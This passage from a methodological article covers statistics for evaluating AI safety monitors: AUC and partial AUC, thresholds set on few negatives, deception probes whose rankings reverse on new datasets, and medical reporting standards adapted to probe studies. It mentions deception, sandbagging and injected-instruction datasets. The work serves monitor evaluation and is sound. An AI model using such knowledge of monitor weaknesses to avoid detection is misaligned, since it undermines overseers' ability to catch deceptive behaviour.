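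A researcher can also plan for precision instead of power. In an example from Shu and Zou, two medical tests have true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.92, and the researcher wants an 80% chance that the confidence interval for the difference in AUC lies above 0.05. She needs 127 participants if the AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 and 434 if she assumes no correlation.

The choice of formula can matter as well. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, published in January, compared the Obuchowski-McClish and Hanley-McNeil methods. These are the numbers of participants per class for 80% power to detect a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82:

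| Correlation between the test results | Obuchowski-McClish | Hanley-McNeil |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,709 | 2,807 |
| 0.5 | 3,018 | 2,092 |
| 0.8 | 1,899 | 909 |

For a difference of 0.04, the numbers are about a quarter as large. Emir and colleagues used the Obuchowski-McClish method for ratings on a scale with a few steps and the Hanley-McNeil method for continuous scores. They conclude that studies using continuous scores need 24% to 53% fewer participants than studies using ratings.

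This conclusion doesn't follow, because the method changed along with the type of data. The Obuchowski-McClish formulas that Emir and colleagues print also give a positive variance for the difference in AUC between two identical tests, which should be zero because the AUCs are always equal. The formula for the variance of one AUC lacks a negative term that the covariance formula includes. Restoring that term lowers the 1,899 to about 800 and the 3,709 to about 2,600, slightly below the Hanley-McNeil numbers. Shu and Zou had also found that Obuchowski's variance formulas tend to give sample sizes that are too large. Coarse ratings can lose information through ties, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

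### When the ROC curves cross

A probe can have a higher AUC than a language model and still detect less at the false positive rate a developer can accept. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a higher mean AUC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama monitor detected more high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, their best probe detected 43% and the best language model detected 55%. The researchers consider neither the probes nor most of the language models good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable, and passing suspicious conversations to a monitor that uses more compute.

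The *partial AUC* is the area under only the part of the curve that matters for such a decision, for instance false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Over that range, the area is 0.1 for a perfect monitor and 0.005 for one that performs at chance. Researchers often rescale it so that these values become 1 and 0.5.

Alfano and colleagues report both measures for a probe called Iris and three language models. They used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, which differed from the long agent conversations used to train the probe. They had set every monitor's threshold on other data, aiming to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations:

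| Monitor | AUC | Partial AUC, rescaled | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

Iris has the highest AUC and the lowest partial AUC. Without the rescaling, its average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 10% is 75%, compared with 80% for DeepSeek. The probe's higher detection rate in the fourth column is misleading because the probe also raised many more false alarms.

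Neither the difference in AUC nor the difference in partial AUC between Iris and DeepSeek is certain. Given the published standard errors, the difference in partial AUC would be significant if the two monitors' estimates had a correlation above roughly 0.2, and the difference in AUC would be significant if their correlation were above roughly 0.5. Both monitors scored the same requests, so a paired test could show whether each difference is significant. The DeLong test covers only the full AUC, but the R package *pROC* includes a paired bootstrap test for partial AUCs.

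The partial AUC is less precise than the full AUC because it depends mostly on the few negatives with the highest scores. The probe's standard error was 0.012 for the partial AUC and 0.004 for the full AUC. A researcher also has to choose the range before seeing the curves, because if they cross, she could pick a range that favors either monitor. The result may not hold on other data. On Alfano and colleagues' main test set of agent conversations, the probe had the highest partial AUC for locating harmful passages.

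Choosing a monitor by its full AUC can discard the better one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a monitor to predict refusals with an objective that counted only false positive rates below 10%. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give a 10% false positive rate, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is only an illustration, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version designed for a 5% false positive rate lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

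### Setting a threshold with few negatives

Detection at a false positive rate of 1% is closer to what a developer needs to know than an AUC, but it takes many negatives to measure. If a monitor flags 2 of 200 harmless conversations, the observed rate is 1%. The *exact* 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.12% to 3.57%. At a true rate of 3.57%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer false alarms, and at 0.12% only a 2.5% chance of two or more. Among a million harmless conversations, the monitor could therefore raise anywhere from 1,200 to 36,000 false alarms. More negatives narrow the interval:

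| False alarms | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 of 200 | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.81% to 1.21% |

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the threshold beforehand. Suppose she instead sets it at the third-highest of the 200 negative scores and flags everything above it. Two negatives will then be flagged whatever the true false positive rate is, so she can't use the observed 1% to check her choice. If the scores are continuous, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 198, so it averages 1.5% and lies between 0.3% and 3.6% in 95% of cases.

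The detection rate becomes uncertain too. The monitor with normally distributed scores described earlier detects 60% at a true false positive rate of 1%, but with a threshold set this way it could detect anywhere from 44% to 78%. A bootstrap can include this variation by choosing the threshold again in every resample, though it won't work well with so few negatives near the threshold. With the 43 negatives in McKenzie and colleagues' smallest test set, a false positive rate of 1% allows no false alarms, so the highest-scoring negative determines the detection rate.

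Gao calculates how many negatives a developer needs to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false positive rate within a given limit. The strictest option is to set the threshold at the highest of m negative scores. The true false positive rate then exceeds 5% with probability 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 0.05 at m = 59. A 1% limit requires 299 negatives. The negatives have to be independent, so 299 versions of ten templates would not be enough.

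Even with enough negatives to meet the minimum, a monitor can miss many positives. Gao tested a monitor on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations with a 5% limit on the false positive rate. Gao had only 69 negatives for setting the threshold, so it had to be the highest negative score. On the test data, the false positive rate was only 0.7%, and the monitor detected 64% of the high-stakes conversations despite an AUC of 0.957. With more negatives, Gao could have used a lower threshold and detected more.

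Even with a large sample of negatives, a threshold may not keep its intended false-alarm rate if deployment differs from the data used to set it. Gao set thresholds for detecting agents that obey injected instructions, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of cases, but the rates on the test data were 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao puts the probability of a rate as high as 18.7% at 0.0017 if the two sets of cases came from the same distribution. Iris's threshold, set for a 1% false-alarm rate, likewise flagged 2% of the harmless requests in the table above.

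The false positive rate also has to be calculated per unit that reviewers handle, such as a whole task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm.

### AUCs below 0.5

An AUC far below 0.5 means a probe has found a strong signal but ranks the examples backwards. Transfer tests in 2026 produced several such AUCs and led to the forum experiment on response formats described in the second section. The author trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The datasets cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, with responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

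Each probe was trained on one dataset and scored on the other two. The probes' mean AUC on held-out examples from their own dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfer tests, the mean AUC was 0.468, but individual AUCs varied widely.

The most extreme results came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging:

| Model | AUC | AUC with the sign reversed |
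|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The bootstrap standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.016, so all five AUCs are at least 14 standard errors below 0.5, too far for sampling error in the test examples to explain. But the five results aren't independent evidence about deception in general, because every model processed the same responses. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned a style or format that correlates with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

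A developer who used one of these probes as trained would flag honest answers first. To correct this, she would need a few labelled examples from the new dataset. With a true AUC of 0.2, five honest and five deceptive examples would reveal the reversal well over 90% of the time. She would then need to flip the probe's sign and measure its AUC on other examples. The flipped sign would be wrong for role-play, however, so a developer whose users produce both kinds of conversation couldn't use one sign for all of them.

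A paired test of two AUCs does not consider whether either probe's scores should be reversed. If one probe has an AUC of 0.16 on new data and another has 0.45, a DeLong test with enough examples will correctly show that the second ranks better. But both rank worse than chance, so a developer without labels should use neither. If she has a few labels, she can reverse the first probe and get an AUC of 0.84, while reversing the second gives only 0.55.

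## Which medical reporting standards carry over to probes?

Some probe comparisons are hard to judge because the paper leaves out one detail. Bajwa and Poesio don't say whether they resampled single examples or whole scenarios, and Kramár and colleagues don't list the number of hard negatives in their tests. Medical researchers had the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests. To address it, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) in 2003, a list of 25 items that every such study should report.

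### What STARD covers

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test with a reference standard, and the result depends heavily on who takes part. If everyone without the disease is a healthy volunteer, for example, the test may look better than it would in a clinic, where people without the disease often have other conditions. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) explains that papers often left out this kind of information, so readers couldn't tell whether the results were biased or would apply elsewhere.

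The updated list has 30 items, arranged in the order of a scientific paper. Nearly half concern the methods, such as how the researchers found participants and compared accuracy, and whether the people who decided the true diagnosis knew the test result. The results should include a participant flow diagram, the distribution of test results for people with and without the disease, and estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals.

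Several items were new in 2015. Researchers now have to state their hypotheses, because it is easier to put a favourable "spin" on the results when no hypothesis was stated. They also have to explain their sample size and say where readers can find the study's registration and protocol.

*Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes eight additions that the STARD group considered. One concerned the cutoffs of continuous tests in papers that report an AUC. It did not win a majority in the group's second survey, and the final list has no separate item for it. A paper can therefore follow STARD and report an AUC without giving a detection rate at any threshold. That would hide a weakness like that of *AgentDecept*'s probe, which had a high AUC but missed many positives at a strict threshold.

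### The version for AI

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues extended the list to tests that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, September 2025). They reviewed the literature, surveyed experts, consulted patients and the public, and ran a Delphi process with more than 240 people. Participants in a Delphi process rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A steering committee settled on the final list after a consensus meeting.

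STARD-AI has 40 numbered items. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, marks 14 entries as new and four as revised. These are the new ones:

| Subject | New entries in STARD-AI |
|---|---|
| Data | Source; labellers and their experience; devices and software versions; collection and preprocessing |
| Test | How the researchers developed it, with the sizes of the training, validation and test sets; intended users |
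| Evaluation | Analysis of errors and of bias against groups; whether the data resemble the intended population; how any external dataset differs from the original data |
| Ethics and access | Ethics approval; fairness and other ethical considerations; commercial interests; access to data and code; whether anyone can audit the stored outputs |

The revised items cover the title or abstract, intended use, eligibility criteria and sample description. Researchers should now give eligibility criteria for data as well as participants, and describe the training, validation and test sets separately.

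The item on external datasets addresses a common weakness of AI tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did at least somewhat worse on external data. Probes have the same problem when they are trained on one kind of deception and tested on another, and it is often more severe.

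*AUDIT-AI* is a useful precedent for probes because it involves no patients. Its "participants" are scientific papers, some written by people and some by a language model, and its "tests" are commercial detectors. The companies selling these detectors don't disclose how they developed them, so the protocol records each detector's version instead.

### Reporting and risk of bias

STARD and STARD-AI are checklists for what a paper should contain. Kachmar and colleagues distinguish complete reporting from *risk of bias*, the possibility that a study's design, conduct or analysis distorted its result. A researcher who picks the best of 30 layers on her test data and says so has reported her method well, but her AUC is still too high.

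Reviewers of diagnostic studies have long used QUADAS-2, a tool published in 2011, to judge risk of bias. It covers patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. For each, the reviewer answers several questions, such as whether the researchers set the threshold in advance, and then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

A comparison can be biased in ways that QUADAS-2 doesn't cover. Yang, Mallett and colleagues, in *QUADAS-C*, cite an overview of 238 reviews that compared diagnostic tests, only two of which had planned or carried out an assessment of bias in the comparisons themselves. Their extension of QUADAS-2 adds 14 questions about comparisons. They agreed on the content with a panel of 24 experts and then tried it out with 44 users. These are the questions that bear most directly on probes, in paraphrase:

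| Question | Example of a "no" in a probe study |
|---|---|
| Did every participant take every test, or did chance decide who took which? | The two AUCs come from different test sets |
| Did the researchers avoid giving one test an advantage? | They tuned the new probe carefully and ran the baseline with default settings |
| Is the reference standard independent of the tests? | GPT-4o supplied the labels and is also one of the monitors |
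| Did the researchers use the same reference standard for every test? | People labelled one monitor's examples and a language model labelled the other's |
| Are the amount of missing data and the reasons for it similar? | A language model refused to score the most harmful examples, but the probe scored them all |

Published probe comparisons have had trouble with the question about advantages. Two examples are Bajwa and Poesio's choice of layers and the choice of token position in *Detection Without Correction*. Both papers reported enough detail for readers to notice the problem.

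One of the older QUADAS-2 questions is whether the researchers avoided a case-control design, in which they collect positives and negatives separately instead of testing everyone who comes in. Deception datasets usually don't meet this standard, because researchers elicit the honest and deceptive responses with different instructions. Lies may be too rare in ordinary conversations for any other design to be practical. But the concern still applies, because separate collection can lead a probe to recognize templates instead of deception.

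QUADAS-C also has no questions about statistical choices, as Chen, Vali and colleagues point out in *How do authors of comparative accuracy studies analyse data*. In their random sample of 200 studies from published reviews of diagnostic tests, 166 drew a conclusion about which test was better. Only 99 used a formal statistical test to compare accuracy, so at least 67 drew a conclusion without one. Ninety-two studies compared AUCs, but only 18 used the DeLong test. Fifteen gave a sample size calculation, and only nine of those were for the comparison.

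Only 15 of the 200 clearly reported how much data was missing or how they handled it, and four of those replaced missing values with zero. If a probe's scores ran from 0 to 1, replacing missing scores with zero would rank those examples as the most harmless in the test set.

The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, which replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. One of its four domains is the analysis, and reviewers rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the whole study. Separate ratings suit probe papers because a paper may contain one AUC from a careful test and dozens from a search over layers. Kachmar and colleagues report that the official guidance recommends using QUADAS-C with QUADAS-3 after some adaptation. They found no final version of QUADAS-AI, a tool for AI studies that its developers announced in 2021.

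### STARD items for a probe study

Most of STARD carries over to probes once test examples take the place of patients. The numbers in brackets are those of the 2015 list:

| STARD item | Carries over? | What a probe study should report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and role (3) | Yes | Which conversations the probe would screen, what happens to those it flags, and whether it replaces another monitor or filters cases for one |
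| Eligibility and source (6 to 9) | Yes | Where and when the examples were generated, by which model, and whether the test set is a random sample or a selection |
| Reference standard (10b, 11, 13b) | Yes | Who or what labelled the examples, an estimate of the error rate, and whether the labellers saw the probes' scores |
| Thresholds (12a) | Yes | Each threshold, the data behind it, and whether the researchers set it before testing |
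| Method of comparison (14) | Yes | The statistical test, the unit it treats as independent, and whether it pairs the probes |
| Exclusions and missing data (15, 16) | Yes | The number of ambiguous, incomplete and unscored responses, and what happened to them |
| Sample size (18) | Yes | The smallest difference of interest, and the numbers of examples and templates needed to detect it |
| Flow diagram (19) | Yes | The number of examples of each class at every step, from collection to the final test set |
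| Patient characteristics (20) | In part | Language, length and subject of the text, in place of age and sex |
| Severity and alternative diagnoses (21) | Yes, in other words | How blatant the positives are, and which negatives resemble them |
| Time between test and reference standard (22) | Rarely | Nothing if the text is saved, because it doesn't change |
| Distribution of results (23) | Yes | A plot of the scores in each class |
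| Accuracy and precision (24) | Yes | An interval for each AUC and for the difference |
| Adverse events (25) | No | Scoring saved text has no side effects |
| Planned and exploratory analyses (17, 28, 29) | Yes | A dated protocol, and a note on every analysis added later |

*AUDIT-AI* treats the items on severity and alternative diagnoses as clinical and inapplicable to its papers, and describes the topics and composition of its collection instead. But these are two of the most useful items for probes. A test set of blatant lies is like a study of patients with advanced disease, because almost any method will do well on it. The equivalent of an alternative diagnosis is a harmless example that looks suspicious, such as an honest mistake, a work of fiction or one of the cybersecurity questions that Kramár and colleagues used as hard negatives.

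**Labelling errors** deserve a number because they limit how high an AUC can be. Suppose a share e₊ of the examples labelled positive are really negative, a share e₋ of those labelled negative are really positive, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores. Then, on average,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − e₊ − e₋) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of 0.95, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.98 would have a measured AUC of 0.93. A measured AUC of 0.99 on these labels would suggest that the probe makes some of the same mistakes as the labeller.

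Errors of this kind have little effect on a comparison. Here they would shrink a true difference of 0.02 to 0.018. But if one monitor shares the labeller's mistakes and the other doesn't, the labels could reverse the ranking. Checking a random sample of the labels by hand gives an estimate of the error rate and may show which monitor the errors favor.

**Exclusions** can have a larger effect. Suppose a fifth of each class is ambiguous, and a probe has an AUC of 0.97 on pairs of clear examples and 0.75 on pairs with at least one ambiguous example. Those with an ambiguous example make up 36% of all pairs, so the AUC on the full test set is 0.89. A researcher who discards the ambiguous examples will report 0.97. A flow diagram would at least show readers that a fifth of the examples are missing.

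### What probe studies need to add

STARD has no items for several details that matter a great deal for probes.

A paper should give the number of *templates* in each class, the number of examples per template, and whether any template appears in both the training and the test data. A template with several examples is much like a patient who contributes several images to a medical study. Kachmar and colleagues propose that reviewers of dental AI record whether a study kept each patient's images in one part of the data and whether its analysis accounted for clustering within patients.

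For the *search*, researchers should report how many layers, pooling rules, training prompts and types of probe they tried, including those whose results they leave out, and which data they used to choose among them. STARD-AI covers test development, but none of its items is about how many versions the researchers tried and rejected.

A paper should report the number of *training runs* and what changed between them, since readers learn less from ten seeds on the same data than from ten redrawn training sets. It should also give the AUC of every run and state which run the main result comes from.

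A paper should give the exact version of the *monitored model*, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model and an update to that model can make them useless. For studies of general-purpose AI models, Kachmar and colleagues recommend recording the exact model identifier, the date of access, the prompts, the settings and any repeat runs. If one model generated the responses and another processed them, as in the forum experiments with text from Llama-3.3-70B, the paper should identify both.

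Much of this fits in one file, with a row for each test example and columns for its template, its label and its score from every probe and training run. Two probes, five runs of each and 600 examples produce only 6,000 scores. With that file, a reader could run a paired test or a cluster bootstrap even if the researchers had done neither. Data sharing was one of the eight additions considered for STARD in 2015, but it did not become an item until STARD-AI.

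### Did STARD improve reporting?

STARD probably improved reporting a little. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which papers reported an average of 1.4 more of the 25 items after STARD appeared (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). Some of that gain may be due to other changes in medical publishing over the same years. More than 200 journals have adopted STARD, but Korevaar and colleagues note that they differ in how far they recommend it to authors and use it in peer review.

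Papers also leave out much of the 2015 list. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound scans in acute care. The studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and the most complete reported 25.8 (the scoring allowed fractions). All 74 gave the scientific background and the objectives, but only five cited STARD in their methods. These scores are a rough measure, because the raters agreed only moderately on which items a paper had reported, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

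For AUCs in particular, the best evidence comes from the review by Dendumrongsup and colleagues of 51 studies with several radiologists. They found these gaps:

| Finding | Studies, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Showed no ROC curve | 21 |
| Showed a ROC curve with its underlying data points | 4 |
| Described the distribution of the scores | 3 |
| Gave no results for individual readers | 13 |
| Did not specify how they fitted the curve | 31 |
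| Had apparent discrepancies between the abstract, text or curve | 5 |

Three studies described their score distributions, and none of the distributions were normal, although a common method of fitting the curve assumes normality. Sixteen studies presented a nonsignificant difference in AUC as evidence that the two methods were equivalent. The reviewed studies may well be better than average, because the reviewers found them through their citations of papers on statistical methods. The studies that omitted results for individual readers are directly comparable to probe papers that report only an average over training runs.

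Including a checklist with a paper doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. In one preprint's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, nine entries are blank, including those for sample size, error analysis, the study protocol, and access to data and code. Under the instructions in EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*, researchers should explain any item they leave out, which would have shown readers why these entries are blank.

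*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 reporting guidelines for medical AI and lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. A probe researcher with little time would do better to release the scores and template labels, which readers can use to check the analysis, than to fill in STARD-AI's 40 items.

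### Complete reports of invalid tests

A paper can satisfy every item in STARD and still base its conclusion on an invalid statistical test. The item on statistical methods requires researchers to report how they compared diagnostic tests, but doesn't require the method to be suitable. For example, "We compared the AUCs from 300 cross-validation splits with a paired t-test" would meet this requirement, even though the t-test ignores the dependence between splits. Stricter journal policies don't seem to solve this problem, according to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*.

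Good reporting can still let readers correct such errors. If that paper also gives the mean difference, its standard deviation across splits, and the sizes of the training and test sets, a reader can calculate the corrected t-test, which she can't do from "p < 0.001" alone. Similarly, she can redo a DeLong test on examples that share templates if she has the scores and knows which examples share a template.

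Researchers cannot repair a dataset in which a word or format reveals the label of every example. They have to collect new examples, such as the matched banners that Li and colleagues used.

### A model results paragraph

In this example, the probes, the language model and all the numbers are invented:

> *Invented example.* We compared an attention probe (A) with a linear probe (B) for flagging deceptive answers from ExampleLM-8B, version 2.1, for human review. For each type of probe, we chose among 48 combinations of layer and training settings by cross-validation on the training templates. We wrote 60 new templates for the test, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in AUC of 0.03, and used them to generate 600 responses. Two people labelled the responses without seeing the probes' scores. We excluded 12 incomplete responses and 24 on which the labellers disagreed, which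 left 276 deceptive and 288 honest ones. The AUC was 0.941 for A (95% interval 0.911 to 0.961) and 0.918 for B (0.884 to 0.943). The difference was 0.023 (0.003 to 0.043, p = 0.02), based on a paired bootstrap of whole templates. Probe A therefore ranked responses better than probe B, but perhaps by less than 0.02, the smallest difference that we had decided would matter. When we included the 24 disputed responses, labelled by a third person, the difference was 0.021 (0.001 to 0.041). We then trained both types of probe on ten redrawn training sets. The attention probes' average advantage was 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.035, allowing for new training sets and new templates), so we do not claim that attention probes are better in general. We had set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 other honest responses. At these thresholds, A detected 50.0% of the deceptive responses and B detected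 43.5%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points (−0.3 to 13.3). A flagged 4 of the 288 honest responses and B flagged 5. Our protocol, posted before we generated the test responses, included all of these analyses except the one with the disputed responses. We have released every score, with its label, template and training run.
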